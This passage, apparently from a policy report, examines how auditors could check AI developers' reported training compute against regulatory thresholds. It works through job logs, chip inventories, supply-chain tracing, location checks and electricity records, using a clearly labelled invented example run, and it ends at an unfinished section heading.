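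*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The rule adds together data centers that share work over a network, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work across sites.

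The example run's 4,096 chips are more than five times this limit. If its developer had a Chinese parent company, the provider would need to know that, and BIS should have a license application on file. But the limit applies to capacity at one time, not to the total FLOP a customer uses. A customer could stay within it with 760 H100s and still use the example run's 7.37 million chip-hours in a little over 13 months.

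The rule may help a compute check most by producing information about customers. Data centers have to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly, and the exporter has to report to BIS to use an exemption for US-based companies in five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Those files could help an auditor link several accounts to one parent company. However, the duty to investigate serves export control, and the license requirement for data centers doesn't apply to a European or American developer that rents chips for its own use. The rule therefore adds little for most of the companies that the EU and state laws cover.

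The EU AI Act does not require a developer's cloud provider to confirm the reported figure, and the provider's data centers may be outside the EU. Erben and colleagues think compute providers could potentially verify usage without seeing proprietary information. The easiest way to arrange this across borders is for the developer to authorize its provider to send the Commission the chip type, count and dates, but nothing about the model. An honest developer close to the threshold would have a reason to agree, since the provider's statement would support half of its hardware calculation. If a developer refused, the Commission could still demand an explanation of the reported figure, but it would be relying on the developer's own records.

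## Developers' own job logs

Most of those records are job logs. A large cluster runs under a scheduler, a program that divides the chips among users. An engineer submits a job, specifying a command to run, the number of chips needed and usually a time limit. The scheduler queues the job until enough chips are free, starts it on particular machines, frees them when it ends and keeps a record of it. Slurm, a common open-source scheduler, stores who submitted the job, which machines it ran on, when it started and stopped, and an exit status that shows whether it finished, crashed or ran out of time. The launch command usually points to the code, and the code's settings file names the dataset.

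A job log shows which jobs used the 7.37 million chip-hours on the example run's bill and what each job was for. Suppose one job trains the model on all 4,096 chips for 610 hours and then crashes. A second job, from the same team and with the same code and data, loads the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and trains for another 1,130 hours. Repairs and tests take up the other 60 hours of the 75 days. An auditor could then assign about 7.1 million chip-hours to one model, which the bill alone wouldn't allow.

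A job that the scheduler marks as failed may still have contributed to the finished model. Training continued from the checkpoint of the job that crashed, so the job's 2.5 million chip-hours went into the model. The EU lets developers leave out failed experiments, but a developer that dropped every job with a failed status would cut the reported figure by about a third.

A developer's job log is weaker evidence than a cloud bill because the developer runs the scheduler. Its administrators can edit or delete records, and its engineers can name a job whatever they like. But the log should also match the dates on the checkpoints and the hours on the bill, so it is easier to mislabel a real job than to invent a consistent history for a false one. An auditor can also make the log much harder to rewrite afterwards by copying it every week during the run.

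### Accounting for every chip-hour

To check whether a developer used its chips for anything else, an auditor needs a log of everything the chips did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this method, called compute accounting, for treaties between countries. Scher and Thiergart think many of their mechanisms would also suit domestic rules. A data center operator keeps a register of what its chips do, and inspectors verify the entries. The operator then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

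Suppose the developer of the example run had its 4,096 chips for a full year. That gives a capacity of 35.9 million chip-hours, a number the auditor should take from a chip inventory and not from the log. The year's account, also invented, might look like this:

| Use | Chip-hours, millions |
|---|---|
| The example run | 7.4 |
| Answering users' questions | 11.8 |
| Experiments and smaller models | 9.2 |
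| Testing and safety evaluations | 1.9 |
| Idle or under repair | 2.6 |
| **Unexplained** | **3.0** |
| **Capacity** | **35.9** |

At full speed, the unexplained hours would yield 1.07×10^25 FLOP, just over the EU threshold of 10^25. At 35% utilization they would yield 3.7×10^24, or 7.5×10^24 in 8-bit arithmetic. The auditor could reasonably conclude that the unexplained hours weren't used for a second run above the threshold.

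But the log leaves too many chip-hours unexplained to show that the example run stayed under the threshold. The run was 8×10^23 FLOP short of it, which the chips can do in about 640,000 chip-hours. An unlogged round of fine-tuning that size would fit into the unexplained hours more than four times over. To rule it out, the auditor would have to account for all but 1.8% of the year's capacity.

The subtraction also depends on the declared rows being accurate. A developer could hide training under "experiments" or "idle". Scher and Thiergart say that arguing from leftover hours is non-trivial under most ways of classifying chip use. Confirming the register by re-running the work requires access to the code, which developers guard closely. Scher and Thiergart also warn that several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together do one large run, so a capacity total that covers only the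 biggest sites may miss a lot of capacity.

### Recomputed work

This accounting is safer in chip-hours than in FLOP, because chips often do more operations than the model's size implies. The backward pass of training needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and have the chips recompute them when needed. If the chips recompute everything once, they do the forward pass twice, which adds two operations per parameter for each token and brings the total to eight, compared with six in the short formula. A run declared at 10^25 FLOP from its parameters and tokens could therefore take about 1.3×10^25 on the chips.

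If the example run worked this way, its chips did 1.2×10^25 operations and reached about 47% of peak speed. A utilization figure measured on the chips would put the run above the EU threshold, while the parameter formula would put it below, at 9.2×10^24. A developer could honestly report either number, so the regulator would have to decide which one it wants. A dishonest developer could also cite recomputation to explain up to a third more work than it declared. Many developers recompute only part of the model, and the job's settings file should show which parts, if any.

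### Verified compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed that AI companies regularly publish how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, with third-party auditors checking the reports (Lifland 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*). The proposal aims to slow the development of more capable AI, for instance by capping the share of compute that goes into it, but the reports would draw on the same records that a threshold check needs. The auditors would have to confirm that the compute they can see is used as declared, and that the company has no other compute hidden from them.

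Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, worked out the details a week later. A company would log every workload in one database, with the chip type, the chip-hours and the time window. The other fields depend on the kind of work:

| Workload | User | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner | Code and datasets; jobs and AI agents it started; the agent that started it |
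| Serving customers | Customer's key or login | Model; tokens; transcript, if the company may keep it; whether the work feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | Access key | As for customers, plus any AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner | Model; tokens; transcript, if the company may keep it; the workload it watches |

The field for work that feeds into training would be useful to the Commission, because EU law counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, and that work can look like ordinary use of a model in a scheduler's log. The links between jobs also matter now that AI agents launch jobs themselves. But the research entries don't name the model, a basic omission for applying a compute threshold. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a user called mchen runs a script called train.py on a dataset called web-mix-v9 for 96,000 chip-hours. An auditor adding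 up the compute for one model would have to work out from the code which model the job was for.

The company would next convert its different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of H100s. Then it would sort the workloads, partly with AI and partly by hand, into those that improve its models' capabilities and those that don't. Work that improves both capabilities and safety counts as capabilities work. The company would estimate idle time separately, including spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use. Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure comes out like this:

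| Category | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers (monitors for misuse) | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Nobody could check a compute threshold from these percentages, because the 64% combines the final training run with experiments and data generation, and there is no breakdown by model. A regulator would need the underlying job records. Verification between rival states would probably also require more than checking a model's training FLOP or the split of compute between training and use, according to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*.

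The published report, which might come out every two weeks, would also explain the method, list discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and estimate the error rate. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include it in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect chief executives to check their numbers more carefully once a false one could get them into trouble. Executives could still lie, and employees could hide work from them.

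Sorting work by purpose gives a company plenty of room to cheat. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, looked for a definition that would hold up even if companies relabelled or reframed their work. (Larsen commented on their drafts, so they are not independent critics.) They think the boundary is too fuzzy to measure perfectly, and would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss capabilities work. A developer near the EU line has a reason to file training under safety evaluations or failed experiments, which are both exempt. An auditor checking the threshold could borrow their rule and count every doubtful job toward the model until the developer shows that it doesn't belong there.

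Dean and Larsen don't think the basic scheme would withstand a company trying to beat it, and they list the attacks they expect. They argue that extra auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even against such a company. That figure is their estimate; the scheme is still a proposal, and nobody has measured its error rate. They posted the same text on the project's blog, where they wrote that they had published quickly and were not very confident in any given detail (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

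Even if the estimate is right, 6% is a lot of compute at a large company. If it refers to total chip-hours, a developer with 100,000 H100s could misreport 53 million chip-hours in a year, or about 6.5×10^25 FLOP at 35% utilization. Any company with more than about 15,000 H100s could hide an entire 10^25 FLOP training run within that margin. An error of that size might be tolerable for a cap on research compute, but not for deciding whether an undeclared model crossed the EU threshold.

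Anthropic had already published a snapshot of its own compute allocation among the measurements it released in mid-September, which Wheatley (2026) covered in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. The public may not see much of what the company's planned outside evaluators find. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, an AI evaluation group, extensive access but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions. Job logs that name datasets and training code would be at least as sensitive as that evidence.

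### Checking a random sample

An auditor can't examine every job in a year of logs, but a random sample can be surprisingly effective. Suppose a share f of the logged chip-hours carries a false label. The auditor picks a chip-hour at random, finds the job it belongs to and compares the label with the code, the data and the output. The chance of landing on an honest entry is 1 − f, so the chance that k independent checks all do so is (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching at least one false label is therefore:

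1 − (1 − f)^k

If 5% of the chip-hours carry a false label, an auditor who checks 60 at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of catching at least one. The auditor should sample chip-hours rather than jobs, because a huge training run may be only two or three entries among hundreds of thousands.

| Share mislabelled | 30 checks | 60 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 45% | 95% |
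| 2% | 45% | 70% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 79% | 95% | over 99.9% |

In the example developer's account, the 640,000 chip-hours that would push the run over the EU threshold are about 2% of the declared hours. With 60 checks, an auditor would have a 70% chance of finding at least one of them, and a 95% chance would take about 150 checks. Dean and Larsen want each disclosure to describe perhaps 30 projects, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. The projects would come only from work labelled as non-capabilities, where a disguised training job would take up a larger share and so be easier to find.

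The formula assumes that the auditor recognizes a false label whenever they check the job. If the auditor misses half of the false labels they check because the jobs are well disguised, the chance of catching at least one in 60 checks, when 5% of jobs are falsely labeled, falls from 95% to 78%.

Random checks of the log can't catch a job that isn't in it, because f is zero and the formula gives zero for any number of checks. A developer who expected this kind of audit would do better to delete a training job than to mislabel it. The auditor can respond by sampling the chips instead, picking a machine and an hour at random and asking which job was running. If unlogged work took up 5% of capacity, 60 of these draws would again have a 95% chance of landing on it, and the developer would have to explain an hour with no entry. If the developer said the chip was idle, the auditor would need a signal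 from outside the log to test that, such as the electric current the chip drew, which *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares with declared workloads. The auditor would also need a list of machines that the developer hadn't written, because a chip missing from the list could never be picked.

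## Chip inventories and asset registers

An inventory used to check a developer's reported compute has to come from the companies that made, sold or leased the chips. The auditor's main worry is that a developer trying to under-report will leave out chips it has, and those are easier to find in a supplier's sales records than in the developer's own paperwork.

### Building the count

The auditor asks each supplier for a list of every AI chip it has shipped to the developer or its affiliates, with serial numbers and delivery dates. The developer provides its purchase orders and its fixed-asset register. The register is the accounting list of equipment a company owns, with the cost, location, start date and disposal date of each item. Leased chips are usually in separate lease schedules, and chips rented by the hour are in neither, so the auditor also needs the leases and the cloud bills. The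 auditor counts each chip from the day it was installed until the day the developer retired it, sold it or gave it back.

Suppose the developer of the example run owned its chips. An invented reconciliation on the last day of the run might look like this:

| | H100 chips |
|---|---|
| Shipped by suppliers to date | 4,626 |
| Faulty chips returned | −18 |
| Chips the developer should have | 4,608 |
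| Counted at the declared cluster | 4,096 |
| **Not found** | **512** |

Eighteen failures a year would be normal for a cluster this size. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. The 512 missing chips would fill 64 servers. If they were still in boxes, they did no training, and warehouse records should show them there. If they worked on the same model for 75 days at 35% utilization, they added 1.15×10^24 FLOP, which would bring the total to 1.03×10^25 FLOP, just over the EU threshold.

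A developer could record chips as scrapped and keep running them, so the auditor should ask for a receipt from whoever took them.

In the hypothetical account drawn from the job logs, 3.0 million of the year's 35.9 million chip-hours were unexplained, too few for a second run above the threshold. If the 512 missing chips had been available all year, they would add 4.5 million chip-hours, raising the unexplained total to 7.5 million. The example run used 7.37 million, so the auditor could no longer rule out a second run of the same size.

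### One unlisted cluster

Suppose the developer had a second cluster of 4,096 H100s that the auditor did not know about. The capacity ceiling for the 75 days would double, from 2.6×10^25 to 5.2×10^25 FLOP. If both clusters trained the same model at 35% utilization, the true total would be 1.8×10^25 FLOP, twice the reported figure.

The second cluster also means the ceiling can't rule out training compute above the 10^26-operation thresholds in California and New York. Even in 8-bit arithmetic, the listed chips could have done at most 5.2×10^25 operations, but the two clusters together could have done up to 1.05×10^26.

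A much smaller omission, about 360 unlisted H100s (45 servers) running at 35% utilization, would be enough to push the example run over the EU threshold. The chips wouldn't have to be in the same building, since one run can span several clusters.

Inspecting the declared site more thoroughly doesn't solve this problem. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on inspecting individual nuclear facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program. The agency later began to consider everything it knew about a country's nuclear capabilities. Scher and Thiergart would rather track AI chips from the factory than search for hidden data centers, because few companies make the chips and a covert site may be hard to detect.

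### Following chips through the supply chain

Nvidia sells some AI chips directly to the companies that use them. Others go through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or through a few large distributors that sell to many small resellers. If the example developer bought from one server builder, the auditor could get nearly the whole list with a single request. If it bought through resellers, Nvidia's records might end with the distributor, and the auditor would have to ask each company in the chain who its customer was.

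Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to follow every chip through this network. They suggest taking a random sample and comparing purchase orders and invoices with shipping documents, carrier tracking data and warehouse receiving reports. They rate this method "low" for effectiveness because companies can forge documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures. An auditor looking for unlisted chips should draw the sample from the suppliers' sales, not the developer's register.

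US exporters file details of their chip shipments with the government, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can see them. These filings record cumulative shipments, so they don't show how many chips are at a site today. They also leave out chips that stay in the United States, and the European Commission would need American cooperation to use the filings. BIS requires inventory logs and half-yearly reports from foreign data centers with a special approval called Data Center Validated End User status, but its general recordkeeping rules don't require such logs.

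### Counting chips on site

In an on-site inspection, the auditor checks the serial numbers of a random sample of chips and compares each rack's inventory with the supplier's records. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method "high", but a 2026 criminal case shows how a company could fool inspectors. US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme involved sending the real servers to China and then filling a site with non-working replicas that carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

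A developer hiding compute could use the same trick to cover for chips it had moved to an unlisted site. Inspectors should therefore confirm that the machines are running and check the labels for tampering. Attestation is a stronger test than checking labels, because a powered-on chip proves its identity with a cryptographic key stored inside it.

A video inspection costs less. Staff carry a camera through the building while the auditor tells them which racks to open and asks them to hold up a code to show that the video is live. Avellar and Grunewald rate it "medium", partly because AI can now generate a convincing fake feed.

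They also propose that BIS recall chips at random. It would pick serial numbers from a central registry and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. They argue that this would add little to the normal replacement of faulty chips, which is plausible for a large export program, but the burden is greater for one cluster. To have a 95% chance of detecting that 5% of the example developer's chips were missing, the auditor would have to recall about 60, more than three times the number that would normally fail in a year.

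### Checking location by signal delay

A chip can also show roughly where it is by answering a message from a server at a known location. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometers away. The chip signs its reply with its private key so the server can confirm that the right chip answered.

Engineers have built a basic version of location verification for the H100. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing location software based on the same principle, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and a network of servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act, which would require some form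 of location check on exported advanced chips.

Someone who controls the network can lengthen the delay by sending the signal on a detour, which makes the location estimate less precise. Faster private lines can shorten the delay, so a chip may seem closer than it is if the system assumes ordinary internet speeds. Scher and Thiergart identify the private key as the main weakness, because anyone who extracted it could answer in the chip's place from another location.

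This method could replace much of the physical count in a compute audit. If 4,096 separate keys respond from the declared site, the auditor can be fairly sure the chips are there. But a chip has to be registered, installed and connected before it can respond, so the method can't reveal a cluster the developer left out of the registry.

### Chips that belong to someone else

The ceiling has to include every chip the developer could use, whoever owned it. If the developer leases chips to another company for part of the year, the auditor can subtract those hours once the other company has confirmed them. Without that confirmation, the developer could report its own training as leased time. The two companies also shouldn't both deduct the same hours, which could happen if the contract is vague about who was using the chips.

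A register may omit overseas clusters when a foreign subsidiary or partner signs the lease. The developer's accounts may still show payments to that company, or the partner's supplier may list the developer as the user. If the chips came through an intermediary, the auditor should compare serial numbers at the foreign site with the manufacturer's records, because the names on the invoices may belong to companies that exist only to buy chips.

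### Different kinds of chips

Researchers often measure mixed fleets of chips in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's older A100 has a peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, against 989 trillion for the H100, so one A100 counts as about 0.32 of an H100. A developer might leave 2,000 A100s off its inventory because they are outdated, which would omit the equivalent of about 630 H100s, more than enough to push the example run over the EU threshold.

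The conversion depends on the number format, as the two ceilings for DeepSeek-V3 illustrate. It is also a poor guide to utilization, since software tuned for one chip may run poorly on another. An auditor should therefore calculate a separate ceiling for each type of chip, at the highest speed the developer could have used, and add the results. Converting everything to H100-hours and then applying 35% utilization would assume that the whole fleet ran as efficiently as the H100s.

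### Company filings

A developer's asset register may include little of the compute it uses, as the prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 share listing shows. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), a newsletter analysis, reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Its compute and infrastructure expense over the same period was $8.9 billion. Other companies own most of the chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's main cloud suppliers, and it also rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

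A filing can put an upper limit on how much compute a company used, but for a company as large as Anthropic, that limit is too high to show whether a model crossed a threshold. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At $2 per H100-hour, $10 billion would buy about 1.8×10^28 FLOP at full speed, or 180 times the 10^26 threshold. Training one model with 10^26 FLOP at 35% utilization would have cost about $160 million, under 2% of the quarter's spending. The filing therefore can't test McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP.

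Audited accounts can show that a small developer is below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Reaching the threshold takes 1.4 million H100-hours at full 8-bit speed, which cost about $2.1 million at $1.50 an hour. A developer whose accounts show less than that for compute is almost certainly below the threshold, provided it owned no chips and received no free cloud credits.

Future commitments are much weaker evidence than money already spent. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported that an amended filing on 10 November put Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. Only $70.7 billion was due in the 12 months after September, and some contracts require payment even if the capacity goes unused. Anthropic also commits to buildings before it commits to the chips inside them, so a signed data center lease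 doesn't prove that any chips exist. Press reports gave other totals, partly because the filing's categories overlap and, as Global Data Center Hub points out, readers can't simply add them up.

The split between uses is more helpful. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the $8.9 billion went to research and development, and that Anthropic estimated less than a third went to serving customers. An auditor could compare that estimate with the company's job logs for the same months. If the logs showed two-thirds of the chip-hours going to customers, the company would have to explain the difference, perhaps by showing that it had served them on cheaper chips.

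Suppliers' filings are a second source on the same contracts. SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at two sites, or about $45 billion in total, according to a passage Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. Forlini reported up to $120.5 billion for the SpaceX deals, but her figure includes agreements signed as late as October. Either company can cancel the May contract with 90 days' notice, so an auditor would need the invoices to know what SpaceX supplied.

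Other deals are harder to trace. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter analysis from before the prospectus was public, found the details of one arrangement spread over four other companies' filings. In that arrangement, a separate company had bought Google chips with about $35 billion of debt and was leasing them to Anthropic. The newsletter also found a $6.8 billion deal with the cloud company CoreWeave in a CoreWeave press release but in none of CoreWeave's SEC filings. *IPO前的军备竞赛*, a report by 龙 on a Chinese financial news site, lists the known contracts and notes that there may be others nobody has announced.

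### Counting from outside

Outsiders can estimate the world's stock of AI chips reasonably well, but their estimates are too coarse to find one cluster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI starts from reported revenue and divides it among the types of chip sold. Chip makers rarely publish exact sales, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% confidence intervals where it can. The example run's 4,096 chips are less than 0.03% of the world total, and a 1% error in that total would be 150,000 chips, or about 37 clusters of the same size.

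Assigning the chips to companies adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns them using chip makers' statements, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. It counts rented chips as the cloud company's, and most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes a separate dataset that estimates the compute OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI use, whoever owns the chips. The estimates combine research, training and serving customers, so they can't show how much compute went into one model. The dataset also doesn't cover smaller companies like the invented developer.

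Satellite images and building permits help locate large data centers. Images can show the buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substation, and permits may list backup generators. Analysts use these to estimate how much power a site can handle, then how many chips that power could run. The error depends heavily on what they assume about the hardware, because newer chips do more operations per watt and a finished building may be half empty. Small clusters are also easy to miss. With cooling, the example run's chips would need about 6 megawatts, roughly 1.4% of the 401-megawatt campus that Anthropic is leasing in Kentucky. An image of that campus wouldn't show whether the cluster was there, but electricity use might.

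## Electricity records and power signals

Every operation on a chip takes energy, and the developer usually buys that energy from a utility that keeps its own records. An electricity meter also records the power drawn by any chips behind it that the developer did not report. An auditor can use the reading to set an upper bound on how much compute a site could have done. Estimating how much it actually did is harder, and researchers have tried to do so with finer power measurements, mostly on one or two chips at a time.

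### From energy to operations

To get from electricity to compute, the auditor removes the energy that never reached the AI chips, then multiplies the rest by the most operations a chip can do per joule:

FLOP ≤ (E ÷ K) × e

E is the electricity the site used, in joules. K is the site's total power divided by the power of its AI chips alone, so it accounts for cooling, networking and the rest of the servers. e is the chip's efficiency, which is its peak speed divided by its power.

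Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so at 989 trillion FLOP per second it does about 1.41×10^12 FLOP per joule. Nvidia says a standard server with eight H100s draws at most about 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip. Cooling and electrical losses of 15 to 20% would bring that to about 1.5 kilowatts, or about 2.14 times the chip's rated power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) multiplies the rated power by 2.03 to cover servers, switches and storage, which gives 1.42 kilowatts per chip before cooling.

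If the example run drew 1.5 kilowatts per chip for all 75 days:

4,096 chips × 1,800 hours × 1.5 kW ≈ 11 GWh ≈ 4.0×10^13 joules

(4.0×10^13 ÷ 2.14) × 1.41×10^12 ≈ 2.6×10^25 FLOP

This result equals the capacity ceiling because both calculations assume that 4,096 chips ran at full power and full speed. A real meter reading would probably be lower. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) found that an eight-chip H100 server drew at most 8.4 kilowatts during training. At that power, the example run's site would use about 9.1 GWh, and the formula would give 2.2×10^25 FLOP.

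The limit that electricity use places on training compute is most useful for developers that used little electricity. Reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP on H100s takes at least 4.2 GWh at the site, or 2.1 GWh if the developer uses 8-bit arithmetic. A developer whose sites used much less than that almost certainly stayed below the threshold. The auditor has to assume the developer used the most efficient chips it could have had, since newer chips do more operations per joule.

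The auditor should also leave a margin, because a chip can use less energy per operation than its data sheet implies. Nvidia's A100 is rated at 400 watts, which is 1.28 trillionths of a joule per 16-bit operation at peak speed. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured as little as 1.10. An upper limit on compute based on the data sheet would have been about 14% too low for that work.

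A meter can help detect the 512 chips missing from the example developer's inventory. If they ran at the same site for the whole 75 days, they would add about 0.8 megawatts. An auditor who expected the declared chips to use 11 GWh wouldn't notice them, because the declared chips would probably use about 9.1 GWh and the missing ones would raise the total only to 10.2 GWh. The auditor would need to measure the declared servers' actual power draw to detect them. A hidden cluster of another 4,096 chips would be obvious because it would double the reading.

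### How much hidden work a meter can miss

Electricity use is a poor guide to the number of operations because the energy used per operation varies so much. Kimpson and colleagues measured between 0.8 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation on the A100. Most of the variation came from the number format, but the values being multiplied also mattered. Even 16-bit operations ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 trillionths of a joule, so the same electricity could power twice as many of them in one case as in another. Training settings also matter. Latif and colleagues cut the total energy used to train an image classifier to a quarter by increasing the batch size, which is the number of images the model processes in each step.

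A dishonest operator could use this range as cover. If the declared work takes less energy than an auditor would allow for, the operator can spend the difference on hidden work and the reading will still fit the declaration. Kimpson and colleagues worked out the most hidden compute that could escape notice this way, as a share β of the chip's capacity ceiling:

β = the smaller of h × (r_max − r_min) ÷ r_hidden + b, and (1 − h) × γ

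In the first expression, h is the declared utilization, r_max and r_min are the most and least energy the declared work might need per operation, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could need. The term b allows for uncertainty about the power a chip draws regardless of its work. The second expression limits hidden work to the time the declared work leaves free, and γ is the speed advantage of the hidden work's number format.

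For 16-bit declared work and 8-bit hidden work on an A100, r_hidden is 0.51 trillionths of a joule, b is about 0.26 and γ is 2. At the example run's 35% utilization:

0.35 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.0

(1 − 0.35) × 2 = 1.3

If the H100 behaved like the A100, the meter could therefore miss hidden work equal to the full capacity ceiling, on top of the 9.2×10^24 FLOP the developer declared. The worst case is 1.16 times capacity, at 42% utilization. This formula assumes the auditor has already confirmed that the declared work ran and which number format it used.

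More knowledge lowers the limit. The table gives the published worst cases and applies the same measurements to the example run. Each row adds to the one above it.

| What the auditor knows besides the energy total | Worst case, share of capacity | Example run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 2.6×10^25 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 | 7.7×10^24 |
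| That any hidden work resembles two tested transformer setups | 0.071 | 1.6×10^24 |
| That the chip had a job loaded throughout | 0.059 | 1.2×10^24 |

Even the last figure exceeds the 8×10^23 FLOP that would put the example run over the EU threshold. The lower rows also require knowing the chip's clock speed, which an operator can change and a power meter can't record. No method of checking the clock speed from outside is ready for use. Without one, Kimpson and colleagues estimate that re-running the declared work would leave β at about 1.

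The formula may overstate how much work a cheater could hide, since it assumes that every uncertainty favors the cheater at once. In a direct test of honest and dishonest jobs that drew equal energy, the dishonest ones hid work worth up to 0.41 of capacity. The true worst case for an A100 is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16. Nobody has worked out the worst case for a whole data center, because the operator could also choose how to spread work among thousands of chips.

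### Utility records, shared sites and on-site power

A utility's records are good evidence because the customer can't alter them. The monthly bill gives total energy and usually peak demand, but a run that starts mid-month won't match the billing period. Large customers' meters often record use every 15 minutes or every hour, which is much more useful. In the example run's job log, the first job crashed after 610 hours, so the hourly record should show a load of about 5 to 6 megawatts from the day the run began, a dip at the crash, and a drop at the end. That pattern would support the developer's dates and its approximate chip count.

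The evidence gets weaker when the developer shares a building. The utility's meter covers every tenant, so the auditor needs readings from the data center operator's own meters on particular halls or rows, and must check whether the operator has ties to the developer. On a campus the size of Anthropic's in Kentucky, the example run's load would be smaller than the ordinary variation in everyone else's use. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) modeled a site that shares chips between training and customer requests and found that the sharing smooths total demand, so a change in one job would be harder to pick out.

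Some data centers generate part of their power on site, often with gas turbines, and the utility's meter doesn't record it. The auditor would have to add the generators' output to the metered total and check it against fuel invoices. At 35% efficiency, generating the example run's 11 GWh would take about 32 GWh of gas, which a supplier's records would show. Continuous emissions meters, where regulators require them, could provide another check. Batteries change when a site draws power but barely affect the total, because they lose only a little energy on each cycle.

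Electricity records can also help regulators look for undeclared runs. Erben and colleagues list energy tracking alongside satellite images as ways to find unreported clusters. Energy tracking works better for large clusters. A site with 100,000 H100s would need about 150 megawatts, and few customers use that much, but a 6-megawatt load could easily be a factory.

### Energy figures in EU model documentation

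The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model" and give it to the AI Office on request, along with the training compute and training time. This applies even to models below the 10^25 threshold. If the figures are detailed enough, the Commission could use them for the electricity-based estimate that Erben and colleagues propose.

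However, the Act lets a provider that doesn't know its energy use estimate it from the compute it used, and an estimate made this way can't confirm the compute. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open model, has this problem. It describes a run, similar to the example run, in which 4,096 chips would take about 90 days to train a 70-billion-parameter model with 6.74×10^24 FLOP. The developers estimated that the run used about 5 GWh by assuming that each chip module drew 560 watts. An auditor who divided 5 GWh by 560 watts would get back the developers' own chip-hours.

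The figure also leaves out cooling, so the utility's total for the same run should be higher. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) used the same method for the next version, but multiplied the 560 watts by chip-hours from the run's logs.

Such estimates are common partly because power readings are hard to recover later. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) notes that researchers usually can't get real-time measurements months or years after training, so they multiply chip-hours by the manufacturer's rated power. To use energy as a check, the Commission would have to tell providers before a run to keep their meter readings. It should also ask where the meter was, because a reading for the chips alone could be less than half the reading for the site.

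### Estimating operations from chip readings

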